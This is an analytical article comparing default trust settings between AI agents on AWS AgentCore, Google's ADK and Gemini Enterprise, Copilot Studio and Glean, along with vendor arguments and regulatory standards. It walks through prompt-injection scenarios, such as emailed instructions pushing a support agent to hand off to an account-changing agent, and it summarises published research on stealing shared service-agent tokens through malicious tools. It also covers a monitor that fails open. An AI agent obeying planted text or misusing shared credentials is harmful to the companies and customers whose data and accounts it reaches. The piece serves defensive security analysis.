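Approving an agent in the registry doesn't give anyone permission to use it. Caylent's *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry*, an article by a consulting firm that worked with AWS on the launch, explains that the registry returns information about an agent but isn't involved in calling it. Whoever wants to use the agent has to connect to it, prove their identity and have permission to invoke it, all separately from the registry.

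According to AWS's launch article, a developer who finds a useful agent gets its address and the kind of sign-in it requires from the registry. The developer then requests access through the company's own process and receives credentials before calling the agent. The sample permissions in AWS's *Prerequisites* also separate finding an agent from calling it. They let a consumer list and search registries, but do not include permission to invoke the agents in the results.

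It makes sense to keep these permissions separate because a curator can judge whether a record is accurate and useful to colleagues, but usually can't know which of the company's hundreds of other agents should be able to issue refunds. The agents may also run outside AWS, where the registry couldn't enforce a decision. Microsoft's retired registry separated finding from using in much the same way.

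In August 2026, AWS further separated searching the registry from invoking agents by moving registry permissions into their own family, a change described in its *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. Until then, they belonged to the same family as AgentCore's, so a policy that allowed every AgentCore action on every resource covered both. A customer can now grant everything in one family without granting anything in the other. The old registry interface closed on 30 October, and AWS did not move customers' records automatically.

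When a curator withdraws an agent's record from the registry, the agent no longer appears in searches, but it keeps running, and callers who have its address and the right permission can still use it. They can also reach an agent that no curator ever approved in the same way. Even with the registry's default review, a company therefore still depends on its invocation permissions to prevent unwanted calls.

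The default controls on who may call an agent are fairly strict. IAM grants a caller nothing until a policy allows it. Classmethod's *I tried deploying an AI agent to AgentCore using AgentCore CLI* reports that in March 2026 the CLI automatically set a new agent to accept callers through IAM and offered no other option. For agents that use the web sign-in standard OAuth instead, AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that AgentCore rejects anonymous requests before checking the agent's own policy. That policy is optional and lets an owner restrict who may call the agent, so it is more flexible than the all-or-nothing switch in Copilot Studio.

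An agent with one of the toolkit's old roles gets past much of this. It already has permission to invoke the other agents in its account, but it may lack their addresses, which are in the registry records. If the company also lets that agent search the registry, perhaps so that it can find help with difficult tasks, a hijacker would have both the permission and the addresses. Neither product's documentation presents this combination as a default. A company would have to create it in stages, first by failing to clean up a trial agent and later by setting up a well-run registry.

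Searching the registry during live requests also creates pressure to give new agents broad permissions. One of Caylent's customers had an orchestrator do this and pick a specialised agent from the results, so that nobody had to maintain a list of agents in the orchestrator. But a narrow IAM policy is also a list of agents, and the company has to update it each time a curator approves another one, or use a wildcard. In its guidance on a related feature, AWS advises customers to use a wildcard only where they intend to allow every resource of that type. A developer who wants the orchestrator to use any agent it finds could truthfully say they meet that condition.

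Since 31 August, users of Amazon Quick, AWS's assistant for business users, have been able to search the registry from within Quick and enable an agent "with a few clicks", according to AWS (2026). The connection details are already filled in, and users can then share the agent with their teams. An administrator first has to connect Quick to the registry, and the agent's own access checks should still apply. Even so, a curator who approves an agent for listing may also be allowing a sales team to enable it the same day.

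Another limit, according to Caylent, is that a registry has one access rule for the whole catalogue, so anyone who may search it can see all of its approved records. AWS's launch article mentions policies that would show different records to different teams, but says some of the features it describes are not yet available. For now, a company that wants to hide its payroll agent from most other agents has to put it in a separate registry.

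### Rules for tools

AgentCore also has a policy feature that checks requests to tools behind a gateway, a shared entry point for an agent's tool calls. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a particular caller on a particular tool, and can add conditions. In an example from AWS, a caller may create an insurance application only if the coverage is no more than 1,000,000. Ordinary software checks the number without using a language model, so persuasive text the agent has read can't override the limit.

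The rules use Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that permits it. A customer gets this closed default only after creating a set of rules and attaching it to a gateway. The feature covers the gateway's tools, so a direct call from one agent to another would presumably bypass it. For those calls, a company still depends on IAM roles and any policy the called agent's owner has written.

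Logging is usually on. AWS records registry searches and administrative actions in CloudTrail, its audit service, which would show an unusual burst of searches by one agent. For the agents themselves, the CLI's deploy command turns on a searchable record of requests in the customer's account if it isn't already running. AWS says that if the developer running the command lacks the permissions for this, the deployment skips the step and continues. The agent then works normally, so its owner may not notice that the record is missing until someone needs it.

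## Google's agent platform: transfer rules in the development kit and the identity agents run under

Google's settings for trust between agents are in two products. The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a set of code libraries for building an agent or a team of agents in Python, TypeScript, Go, Java or Kotlin. Gemini Enterprise is a web app where a company's employees use agents, including ones its developers have built with ADK.

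Developers can host those agents on Google's cloud platform for AI, which was called Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when Google made it part of a new Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) attributed the change to the growing number of agents that work across several systems. The hosting service, formerly Agent Engine, is now called Agent Runtime in the documentation. Security research from early 2026 uses the old names. Google's pages on the trust settings are undated.

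### How one agent hands over a conversation

A developer using the kit arranges agents in a tree by listing each parent's sub-agents in the code. An agent can have only one parent, and an agent outside the tree can't receive a transfer. As in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, an attacker who plants text for an agent to read might misuse an existing connection but shouldn't be able to create one.

Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* gives the example of a help desk whose coordinator has one sub-agent for billing and one for technical support. When a user writes that a payment has failed, the coordinator's model compares the message with the sub-agents' descriptions and calls `transfer_to_agent` with "Billing" as the target. The kit intercepts the call, finds the agent of that name in the agent tree and makes it the active agent. Transfers are on by default for any agent that has sub-agents.

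The billing agent then talks to the user directly. A sub-agent in Google's kit keeps the conversation until its own model transfers it to another agent. Google's *Build collaborative agent teams* calls this "chat" mode and describes it as the default. In Agentforce, the Super Agent instead gets the result back and answers the user itself.

Two settings on each sub-agent limit where it can send the conversation next. `disallow_transfer_to_parent` blocks transfers to its parent, and `disallow_transfer_to_peers` blocks transfers to its siblings, the other sub-agents of the same parent. Both are false by default, so both kinds of transfer are allowed. Google's *BaseAgent* reference page gives these defaults for Kotlin, and *Transfer Control*, a third-party guide, gives the same ones for Python.

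### Twelve transfers or three

Suppose the help desk gets a third sub-agent, Records, which can change customers' account details. These are the transfers each agent can make when all three sub-agents have the same settings:

| Active agent | Can transfer to, by default | Can transfer to, with both settings on |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Billing, Support, Records | Billing, Support, Records |
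| Billing | Coordinator, Support, Records | none |
| Support | Coordinator, Billing, Records | none |
| Records | Coordinator, Billing, Support | none |

The defaults allow twelve transfers, which is every possible pairing of four agents. With both settings on, only the coordinator's three remain.

If Support reads a customer's email that contains planted instructions to change an account, it can by default transfer the conversation directly to Records. Forbidding only transfers between siblings leaves six possible transfers. Support can then no longer transfer directly to Records, but it can return the conversation to the coordinator, which can send it to Records. Forbidding only transfers to the parent leaves nine, including the one from Support to Records. A developer who wants to block both routes from Support to Records therefore needs both settings on Support.

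Google designed the settings mainly to control conversations. It recommends forbidding transfer to the parent for sub-agents that do one small job, such as translating or summarising, and leaving it allowed for those that should handle follow-up questions, such as billing and support agents. *Transfer Control* recommends the opposite for specialists. It gives a billing agent as its example of an agent that should have both settings on, and describes this as the most common pattern.

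The disagreement is about convenience as well as safety. According to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*, a sub-agent that can't transfer to its parent also can't go on replying to the user, because the user could otherwise get stuck with it. The user's next message usually goes to the parent, which has to choose a sub-agent again. This adds delay and gives the parent another chance to choose wrongly. Google's advice is reasonable for a billing agent that only answers questions, but the third-party advice is better for one that reads customers' emails and has a sibling that can change their accounts.

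It's unclear whether the development kit enforces its transfer settings equally strictly in every programming language. In the Kotlin version, a forbidden transfer makes the run fail with an error. Google's general guide describes the kit looking up the target agent from the root of the agent tree, but doesn't mention checking at that step whether the transfer is allowed. A developer who relies on the settings for security should test what happens when the model tries to transfer to a forbidden agent.

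Turning on both settings removes some routes between agents, but planted text can still reach other agents without a transfer. By default, each agent's model receives the relevant conversation history, so if Support repeats part of the hostile email in its answer, the coordinator may read it on the next turn and send the conversation to Records. Agents in the same session can also read and write shared data, and a developer can have one agent's answer inserted into another's instructions.

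Developers can also avoid handing over the conversation by wrapping an agent as a tool, so that the caller gets its answer back and stays in control. Since version 2.0 of the kit, they can also put a sub-agent in "task" or "single-turn" mode. In either mode, the sub-agent works in a separate branch of the session and returns to its parent automatically. According to Google's Kotlin reference, it then appears to the parent as a tool rather than a transfer target. A single-turn agent can't talk to the user, while a task agent can ask for clarification but can't have sub-agents of its own. For the help desk, single-turn mode would suit Records better than the default, because Records needs to make one change and report back. The coordinator could still call Records for a bad reason, so the tool that changes accounts would need its own protection.

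Google has a separate product for agents that serve customers, with optional fixed rules for transfers between parent and child agents. A rule can force a transfer when a condition is met, or block one until the condition is met, for example until the user has signed in. Google Cloud's *Handoff rules* says written instructions can do much the same, but that such control "is not deterministic". Salesforce's delivery example, where a fixed rule had to correct the model's routing, supports this.

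OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) records a case of privilege escalation between agents, but it doesn't list the transfer defaults as a cause. Google responded by deleting vulnerable workflows and patching the flaws.

### Tools run without confirmation

By default, a tool in the kit runs as soon as the agent calls it. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes how to make a tool wait for confirmation first. Developers can turn on a setting for each tool in Python, Go and Java, but in TypeScript they have to write the logic inside the tool. Google marks the feature as experimental.

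The developer can also set a threshold above which a tool requires confirmation. In one of Google's examples, an expense reimbursement tool asks for confirmation when the amount is over 1,000. Planted text can't override the threshold, as with AgentCore's rules for tools, but it could still get an agent to make several smaller claims.

Confirmation can come from the wrong person, or from software. An application can send it on the user's behalf, and Google says a "supervising system" may take the place of a human. Google's TypeScript sample for expenses tells the employee that amounts over 1,000 need a manager's approval. But the code checks only that someone has confirmed, so if the employee clicks "Confirm", the tool reports that a manager has approved the claim. A developer who copies this sample would need to add a check of the approver's identity before using it for real money.

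### Who can add an agent to Gemini Enterprise

Gemini Enterprise has a more closed default, because only users with the Gemini Enterprise Admin role can register an agent. According to Google Cloud's *Register and manage A2A agents*, an administrator can paste in the agent card of an A2A agent, which may run on any vendor's platform, or import the agent from Google's Agent Registry. For an ADK agent on Agent Runtime, the administrator enters a name, a description and the agent's address. A maker therefore needs an administrator to register a finished agent before it appears in the app, whereas a Copilot Studio maker can publish and share one directly.

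As in Agentforce, a language model uses an agent's description to decide whether to invoke it, according to Google Cloud's *Register and manage ADK agents hosted on Agent Runtime*. Google Cloud says Gemini Enterprise also has a Core Assistant that handles messages when the user hasn't picked an agent. Registering an agent therefore presumably lets the app send it requests that employees never addressed to it. An administrator who registers an outside vendor's agent by pasting its card accepts the vendor's description unless they edit it first. A description that overstates what the agent can do could attract requests meant for other agents.

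It is unclear from the registration instructions who can see a new agent at first. Google Cloud says registration makes an agent available to users within the app, but it gives separate instructions for sharing the agent with them, which suggests that not everyone gets access immediately. An administrator would do well to check an agent's sharing settings right after registration, especially if the agent can reach sensitive data.

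Google Cloud advises against long chains of sub-agents in Gemini Enterprise because each handoff adds another wait for a model. Keeping chains short for speed also limits how far planted text can spread, much as Salesforce's cap on the number of Connected Subagents does.

### When users have to consent

Gemini Enterprise requests a user's consent only if the agent will use that user's access. An administrator can set this up with OAuth, the web sign-in standard, when registering the agent. The user then signs in and agrees, and the app passes the resulting token to the agent. Some ADK agents can instead request consent later, when one of their tools first needs the user's access.

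Setting up OAuth is optional. If an agent doesn't need the user's access and its address accepts requests without a user's token, the administrator can click "Skip & Finish". Employees then won't see a consent screen from this set-up, but the agent may still reach company data through its own account. This makes a consent screen a poor guide to risk, because an agent whose account can read every customer file may not need anyone's consent, even though an agent that reads one employee's calendar needs hers.

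An agent that uses its own account has to work out what each user is allowed to see. Gemini Enterprise sends ADK agents the user's email address for this purpose. The address comes from the app, not from the person typing, so this is safer than the ServiceNow connection that accepted an address from any caller. But the developer still has to write the permission check. Without it, every employee who can use the agent may get whatever its account can read.

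Without OAuth, Gemini Enterprise automatically identifies itself to an agent only if the agent uses the default address on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting applications. It attaches a signed token to the request, which Cloud Run can check before letting the request through. Agents with a custom domain, or behind a load balancer or a separate gateway, don't get the token. Gemini Enterprise also can't send an API key, and it ignores the sign-in requirements listed in an agent's card.

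If the administrator skips OAuth, an A2A agent on another company's servers may receive requests with no credentials. The agent has to accept these requests for the connection to work, so anyone else who learns its address might also be able to send them, unless its owner restricts access in some other way. Google Cloud tells administrators not to skip OAuth for agents behind Apigee, its product for managing access to APIs.

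### What the registry, gateway and identities require

Most of Google's newer controls need someone to set them up. Importing an agent from the Agent Registry requires the admin role and a configured Agent Gateway, which the app's traffic to agents then passes through. Google Cloud doesn't list a gateway among the requirements for registering an agent by pasting in its agent card. A company without a gateway can still connect outside agents this way, which is quicker but gives it less control over their traffic.

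Agent Identity gives an agent its own account, which an administrator can grant specific permissions. In Google Cloud's instructions for A2A agents that ask for users' consent through Agent Identity, the developer has to select this kind of identity when deploying the agent, which suggests that an agent doesn't get one automatically. Someone then has to grant the new account a role before it can use the system that stores users' sign-ins, so access to those sign-ins is closed by default.

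### The account that agents shared

In early 2026, two security companies examined the default account that deployed agents ran under. It was a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. Each Google Cloud project, which groups a customer's resources and permissions, had one such account for the agent service. Within a project, all agents that kept the default therefore shared an identity, and any permission granted to it applied to all of them.

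In *Double Agent*, an article for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) acted as an employee who could update an existing agent but had few other rights. They hid remote-control code in a currency conversion tool, then uploaded the changed agent. They didn't need permission to use the company's storage, because the upload could go through a public storage area belonging to any account. When someone used the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine. From there, they requested the service agent's access token from Google's metadata service, which supplies software on a cloud machine with its credentials.

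With the token, they could read all chat sessions, agents' stored memories and files in the project's storage. The permission on memories was a wildcard, so it should also have let an attacker alter them. Shparaga and Hasson's list doesn't include permission to invoke other agents, which the role from Amazon's starter toolkit had. But an attacker who can change another agent's memories may be able to influence that agent without invoking it.

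Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports a similar test, which The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026) covered on 31 March. The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested the service agent's credentials, and deployed it in their own project. The credentials gave them read access to everything in the project's storage. They could also download restricted software packages from Google's repositories, including parts of the system that runs agents, and read deployment files in a Google-managed project.

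The account's token had broad access scopes that covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit those scopes. But a scope only sets an upper limit on what a token can do, and the account lacked the permissions it also needed to open anyone's mail or files. Google told Unit 42 that the service agent couldn't alter the packages it uses in production, so an attacker couldn't have used this route to plant code in other customers' agents.

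In both tests, the attacker controlled the agent's code. As with Amazon's toolkit role, planted text alone would work only against an agent that can run code or send its own requests. The more likely attackers are an employee with permission to update agents, or an outsider who gets a company to deploy a ready-made agent containing a malicious tool. Unit 42 warns about ready-made agents because developers increasingly share them. Both companies that ran the tests sell security products, but they list the specific permissions they found, and Google didn't dispute them in either account.

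Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 says its original code may no longer work because Google has changed the kit's deployment process, but it doesn't say that the change reduced the account's permissions.

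Google's recommendation makes the default harder to defend, because an agent that can work with a narrower account doesn't need read access to all of a project's storage. A broad account is helpful during a trial because developers don't have to find out which permissions are missing each time an agent fails. But as with Amazon's toolkit, the remedy depends on customers reading the documentation.

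The transfer settings in the development kit wouldn't have contained either attack. A developer deploys a tree of agents as one application, so they presumably all run under the same account. At the help desk, the settings could stop Support from transferring a conversation to Records. But if Support had a tool that could run code, an attacker who took over Support could use any permission the shared account had for Records' work.

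## How the defaults compare and how vendors defend them

The table shows each platform's default behavior. Each entry gives the date of the document or test it relies on, though many vendor pages are undated. Amazon's row covers AgentCore because AWS no longer accepts new customers for its older product, according to AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*. Google's row covers agents built with its development kit and hosted on Agent Runtime.

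| Platform | Can other agents find it? | Who connects them? | Whose permissions apply? | Does a person approve? | Does the called agent's owner see the call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Yes, within the channel's team (Nov 2025) | The platform, on publication (Nov 2025) | The user's (Sept 2026) | Probably, for new tools (undated) | Not documented |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Makers can, if it is shared with them (undated) | The calling agent's maker (undated) | The user's, for most tools (Feb 2026) | Switch per tool, default unclear (Sept 2026) | Not in its activity tab (Dec 2025) |
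| Salesforce Agentforce | No automatic search (undated) | The calling agent's builder (undated) | The user's, or a service agent's own (undated) | Not for custom actions (undated) | Yes, if session tracing is on (undated) |
| Amazon AgentCore | Only after registry approval (Apr 2026) | Whoever grants permission; the starter toolkit granted it to all (Nov 2025) | The agent's role (undated) | Only if a developer adds it (undated) | In the account's request log, usually on (undated) |
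| Google | Yes, where the registry is set up (undated) | The developer, who lists sub-agents (undated) | A shared service account (early 2026) | No (undated) | Not documented |

Only ServiceNow really fits the expectation that low-code products, whose users often have no security training, will be open and that products for developers will require explicit connections. Agentforce and Copilot Studio users have to add each agent by hand, although the Copilot Studio setting that permits the connection is open. The broadest permission in the table came from Amazon's starter toolkit, which is for developers.

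By default, none of the five platforms requires the called agent's owner to approve a particular caller. Copilot Studio comes closest, because the owner must share the agent with the maker who wants to connect to it. Microsoft (2025) also announced at its Build conference that sharing an agent with another maker would require consent. But that consent covers the other maker, who can then connect any number of agents.

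The defaults for contact between agents and for tool approval also vary separately. Now Assist connects agents automatically but seems to require approval for new tools, while Agentforce and Google's kit require someone to connect the agents but then let most tools run without approval. Ranking the platforms from open to closed would hide this difference. An attack like the one on ServiceNow needs both a route to a capable agent and a tool that runs without approval.

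One vendor can have opposite defaults in different products. Amazon's registry hides an agent until someone approves its record, while the toolkit's roles let every agent call every other. At Google, only an administrator can add an agent to Gemini Enterprise. But according to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, deploying an agent to Agent Runtime registers it automatically if the company has set up Agent Registry in that project. Developers and orchestrators can then find the agent, although they presumably still need permission to call it.

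Google's registry collects an A2A agent's skills from the agent's card and keeps the entry up to date. It can't capture the address or skills of other agents, so a search reveals little more than that they exist. Agents in other projects aren't included unless someone registers them by hand.

Google's hosting services also differ. On Cloud Run, a developer has to add a flag to register an agent, and deployment with that flag fails unless the agent has its own identity. Agent Runtime registers agents automatically and makes a separate identity optional, and both defaults are riskier than Cloud Run's.

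### Agents that find help unaided

Nobody can predict every agent a task will need, and a list of permitted helpers goes out of date. Vendors make this case mostly by pointing to reuse. Google Cloud's *Register agents* says the benefit of publishing an agent's skills is that colleagues and orchestrators can "find and reuse your work". AWS describes teams that duplicate work because they couldn't discover that it already existed.

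Reuse can improve security. Zenity Labs, which criticises Microsoft's default, compares a connected agent to a function in a program. If ten agents each have their own copy of the logic for sending email, someone has to fix any mistake in it ten times, rather than once in a shared agent.

These arguments support making agents easy to find, but they don't show that agents should be able to call each other before anyone has agreed to it. AWS lists an approval workflow alongside discovery as a reason to use its registry, and Salesforce sells the same kind of collaboration between agents using connections that a builder sets up by hand. The open default adds combinations of agents that nobody foresaw or reviewed.

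AppOmni advises ServiceNow customers to divide their agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task. This is a reasonable compromise because agents can still find help on their own within a team, although some useful combinations across teams will never happen. Neither Google nor AWS gives a figure for how much work agents complete through unplanned discovery, so it's hard to judge how much useful work would be lost.

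### Quick set-up

AWS advertises the starter toolkit's automatic roles by promising that one command "creates everything you need". This is useful, because the policy a developer needs just to use the toolkit has nine blocks of permissions, and an agent's own role needs more. A newcomer who had to write these by hand might well give up, or grant the agent full access to stop the error messages.

A program that writes permissions automatically can write narrow ones. AWS's toolkit creates the repository that holds the agent's packaged software, so it already has the repository's name. AWS's advice for production includes a policy that limits an agent to that one repository, and the toolkit could fill in the name without making the developer wait longer. AWS's newer command-line program already gives agents narrower policies.

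Google's remedy is even simpler: a developer can give an agent its own identity by adding `--agent-identity` to the deploy command, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. By default, that identity can access the agent's own sessions, memories and logs. Google also ties the identity's credentials to a certificate, so a stolen token normally fails elsewhere. Code running inside the agent could presumably still use the token there, but it would no longer have access to an account that other agents share.

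Google says this kind of identity is more secure than a service account and recommends the command-line tool for learners and prototypes. If a beginner can easily set one flag, it's hard to see why speed requires the weaker option to be the default.

### For development only

AWS also defends the toolkit by saying that its roles are for development and testing. A first trial should work right away, and it may contain no real data. A well-run company reviews software before release, and by then its security team knows what the agent needs and can narrow the permissions.

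Nothing in the role marks it as temporary. AWS gives each one a name that starts with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime`, followed by the region and a code. Someone reviewing a long list of roles would have no reason to suspect that this one was unfit for production. AWS could put "development" in the name, or have the role expire after 30 days unless a developer renews it. Either would be harder to miss than a note in the documentation.

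AWS offers good tools for removing excess permissions. One compares a role's permissions with those it has used, as recorded in the audit log, and proposes a narrower policy. AWS also advises setting a permissions boundary on every agent's role. Both depend on someone realising that an old trial role needs attention.

### The environment as the boundary

Open contact is less worrying if everything inside an environment belongs to people who trust each other. Microsoft's 2025 announcement describes such a set-up, in which administrators create a "green zone" by sending each maker to a personal development environment. There, "any agent in the same environment" means any of the maker's own agents, so an open connection setting does almost no harm. When an agent is finished, an automated process certifies it and moves it to production.

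This routing is off until an administrator turns it on. The argument is also weakest in production, where finished agents from many makers may share an environment and have real data and tools. A company can divide production into several environments, but agents that need to work together will tend to end up in the same one.

An environment's boundary also can't keep out hostile instructions planted in text. It limits which accounts and agents can get in, but the instructions arrive in a ticket, web form or email that an agent inside is supposed to read. The boundary does limit the damage. For example, if an AWS account had contained only one agent, the toolkit's roles would have exposed no others.

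Anand and colleagues describe delegation between a customer's Salesforce orgs as taking place within a "trust boundary", but Salesforce also carries the user's identity from one org to the other and limits delegation to one step. Salesforce would have had less reason to add these two controls if it considered the boundary sufficient.

### Intended and documented behaviour

ServiceNow and Google both told researchers that their products were working as intended. This answer has some merit, because customers build on documented behaviour and would suffer if a vendor treated every risky setting as a bug and changed it without warning. Patches are also better suited to coding mistakes than to settings, which may be right for one company and wrong for another.

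The answer doesn't address whether the vendor chose a good default. AWS clearly documents the danger of injected instructions in its help page on user confirmation, but it leaves confirmation off by default. The page doesn't protect developers who haven't read it.

Documentation can also omit the default. AWS's *AssociateAgentCollaborator* describes the command that attaches one Bedrock agent to another. An optional field determines whether the second agent receives the conversation history. AWS lists the field's two possible values but doesn't state which one applies when the developer leaves it out, so a developer would have to run a test to find out. Copilot Studio passes the history on by default.

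### Shared responsibility

No vendor can know which of a customer's agents handles payroll or which employees should be able to use it. Microsoft tells makers that connected agents might have different privileges and need governance, and only the customer can provide most of that governance. It's therefore fair to hold the customer responsible for the settings it chooses.

A default, however, applies before the customer chooses anything. The vendor alone sets it, and usually knows more about the consequences than a new customer does.

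Customers also need information and controls to meet their responsibilities. *AI Agents*, the ServiceNow entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists access controls and a panel of decision logs that covers several agents. But it records "None found" under risks evaluated, safety results and third-party testing. ServiceNow may have done such work privately, but customers can't use results they haven't seen. Copilot Studio has no setting that lets an owner accept calls from one agent and refuse the rest, so the owner can't really be held responsible for that choice.

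### Built-in injection filters

Microsoft described Copilot Studio agents as "secure by default" when it announced a preview due to reach all customers by 10 September 2025. The phrase referred to filters that block suspicious prompts, whether from the user or from text the agent reads. In its earlier announcement, Microsoft used the phrase for the filter on outside text and a display of each agent's protection status. It listed user sign-in requirements separately, as options for administrators. Neither use of the phrase covers which agents may connect to each other.

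The filters are still a good default. They protect customers who have never looked at their settings, they don't break existing agents, and Microsoft can presumably improve them for everyone at once. Amazon's equivalent stopped every attack in Unit 42's test, but only after the developer turned it on.

A filter has to recognise the hostile text, though, and attackers can keep rewording it. AppOmni's attack worked while ServiceNow's protection was on. Permissions are more reliable because they apply even when the filter misses an attack. An agent without access to the payments agent can't make a payment through it, even if hostile text leads it to try.

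Microsoft acknowledges that built-in protections "may not be enough" for organisations with advanced security needs. The preview lets them connect their own monitoring system. Before an agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's prompt, the chat history, and the planned tools with their input values, and the monitor can block the action. Checking all of this is better than checking the prompt alone, because an email to an unfamiliar address looks odd even if the text that caused it didn't.

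If the monitor doesn't answer within one second, the agent continues as if the monitor had approved. Microsoft had a practical reason for this default, since a slow monitor could otherwise hold up every agent in the company. The default makes sense for an agent that looks up opening hours but not for one that issues refunds, and the announcement mentions no way to set the two differently.

### The risk of breaking working agents

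If a new default stops an agent that answers customers overnight, the harm is immediate and certain, whereas the attack it was meant to prevent may never come. Vendors seldom state this reasoning outright, but it explains several of their decisions. ServiceNow left upgraded customers on an older, open default so that their agents would keep running, and Microsoft shipped its control over maker credentials switched off.

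This is a strong reason not to close a setting for everyone overnight. It doesn't apply to new customers, who have no existing setup to break, and it weakens if the vendor gives notice and a way to opt out. Salesforce enforced its list of trusted addresses for existing customers after ForcedLeak, even though some had to update their lists to avoid disruption.

Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, has also changed a default for existing agents. According to Glean's undated page *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, write tools in its web app used to run immediately and now wait for approval. A write tool creates or changes data in another system, for example by sending an email or updating a Salesforce record. The user sees the proposed action and the application it would change, then allows or cancels it. Some tools also let the user edit the content first. Signing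 in to an application doesn't count as approval.

Glean reduced the disruption by leaving exceptions:

- The change applies only to interactive sessions in the web app. Agents in Slack and Microsoft Teams behave as before.
- A builder can set a step to run without confirmation if an administrator has made the tool eligible.
- Scheduled and background agents can write without asking under the same two conditions. If a run is blocked, an optional inbox can notify a user, who decides whether it should proceed.
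- Glean doesn't automatically restrict destructive tools. Administrators and builders have to exclude them by hand.

The second exception is wider than it looks, because new tools are now eligible by default to run without confirmation. Tools that nobody had configured also became eligible, while explicit choices stayed as they were. Agents still ask for confirmation until a builder ticks a box, but an administrator who has never opened the settings page has in effect already allowed the builder to do so. According to Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation*, which appears to be older, an administrator has to turn on the equivalent setting for background agents. A customer relying on that document could think the setting was off when it is now on by default.

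Glean treats outside agents more strictly. Its plugin lets coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code use Glean's write tools. Glean still asks for confirmation even if the user has told Claude Code to skip permission prompts, although the user can turn off Glean's confirmations for each connected application. A permissive setting on the calling agent therefore doesn't automatically apply to the tools it calls. Many agent-to-agent connections lack this protection.

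Glean requires confirmation by default, which makes it hard to argue that doing so is commercially impossible. It's weaker evidence that confirmation works well in practice, because Glean doesn't report how often builders turn it off or how often users click "Approve All" when an agent proposes several changes at once. Its rule covers agents writing data, but not which agents may contact each other.

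### What official standards ask for

Secure by Design, the 2023 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, makes the general case against insecure defaults. It asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products that are safe without extra configuration. It recommends giving customers a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each protection, instead of a long "hardening guide" that explains how to secure the product. It also recommends putting security ahead of compatibility with older versions.

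ServiceNow's current arrangement is closer to a hardening guide, since customers have to learn about teams and then separate their agents. Under the 2023 guidance, a newly published agent would be hidden from other agents, and the administrator would read about second-order prompt injection before making the agent discoverable. However, vendors are not legally required to follow the guidance.

CISA was also one of the six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, it focuses on systems in which several agents work together. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, it advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Those priorities count against allowing open contact mainly for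 convenience.

Vendors can find some support in the 2026 guidance too. Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* lists "making agents secure by default" among the steps for deploying agents, alongside isolating them and introducing them gradually. Customers do much of the deploying, so some of this work is theirs. The two documents are compatible if the vendor ships a closed setting and the customer decides where to open it.

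The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further because it is binding. It requires products with digital elements to reach the market with a "secure by default configuration", based on a risk assessment. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026 and to provide secure defaults from 11 December 2027.

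The Act covers only some cloud services. A vendor's remote data processing is covered if the vendor designed it, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If a mobile app depends on its maker's servers, for example, the Act would cover those servers. It generally doesn't cover software that a customer uses entirely through a browser. Many cloud providers instead have security duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, which mainly covers how a provider manages risks to its own systems and services and has no equivalent rule on a product's default settings.

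Most of the defaults in the table belong to hosted services, so many of them probably fall outside the Act's requirement. The version of ServiceNow that customers install on their own servers is more likely to count as a product under the Act. Even for that version, the Act doesn't specify whether a secure default means that agents can't find each other, that they act only with approval, or something else. ServiceNow could argue that supervised tools make automatic teams secure enough, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was right.

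## Whether administrators change defaults

An open default does little harm if administrators close it soon after buying the product. Security companies tend to assume that they don't, and the available measurements support a narrower version of this claim. Customers mostly keep a default that doesn't get in their way, especially if nobody asks them about it. They do change defaults that stop something from working, and on agent platforms this often makes the settings less safe.

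### Counts from agent platforms

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many ServiceNow customers have split up their automatic teams, how many Copilot Studio owners have turned off the switch that lets other agents connect, or how many developers have forbidden transfers in Google's kit. The vendors could probably find out. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) uses the company's own data to report which industries use Copilot Studio and Agent Builder agents, and Microsoft could presumably count connection settings in a similar way.

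The closest direct measurement on an AI platform comes from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which found that 97% of Azure organisations had kept the default under which Microsoft's Azure Foundry service creates long-lived access keys. Datadog advises against this default. The keys never expire, so a thief can keep using one until someone revokes it. The report uses September data from thousands of customers of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security. Among organisations on Amazon Bedrock, 17% used long-lived keys, as did nearly half of those using Google's Gemini. The three figures are only loosely comparable, because the Azure one counts organisations where the keys exist and the other two count organisations that use them.

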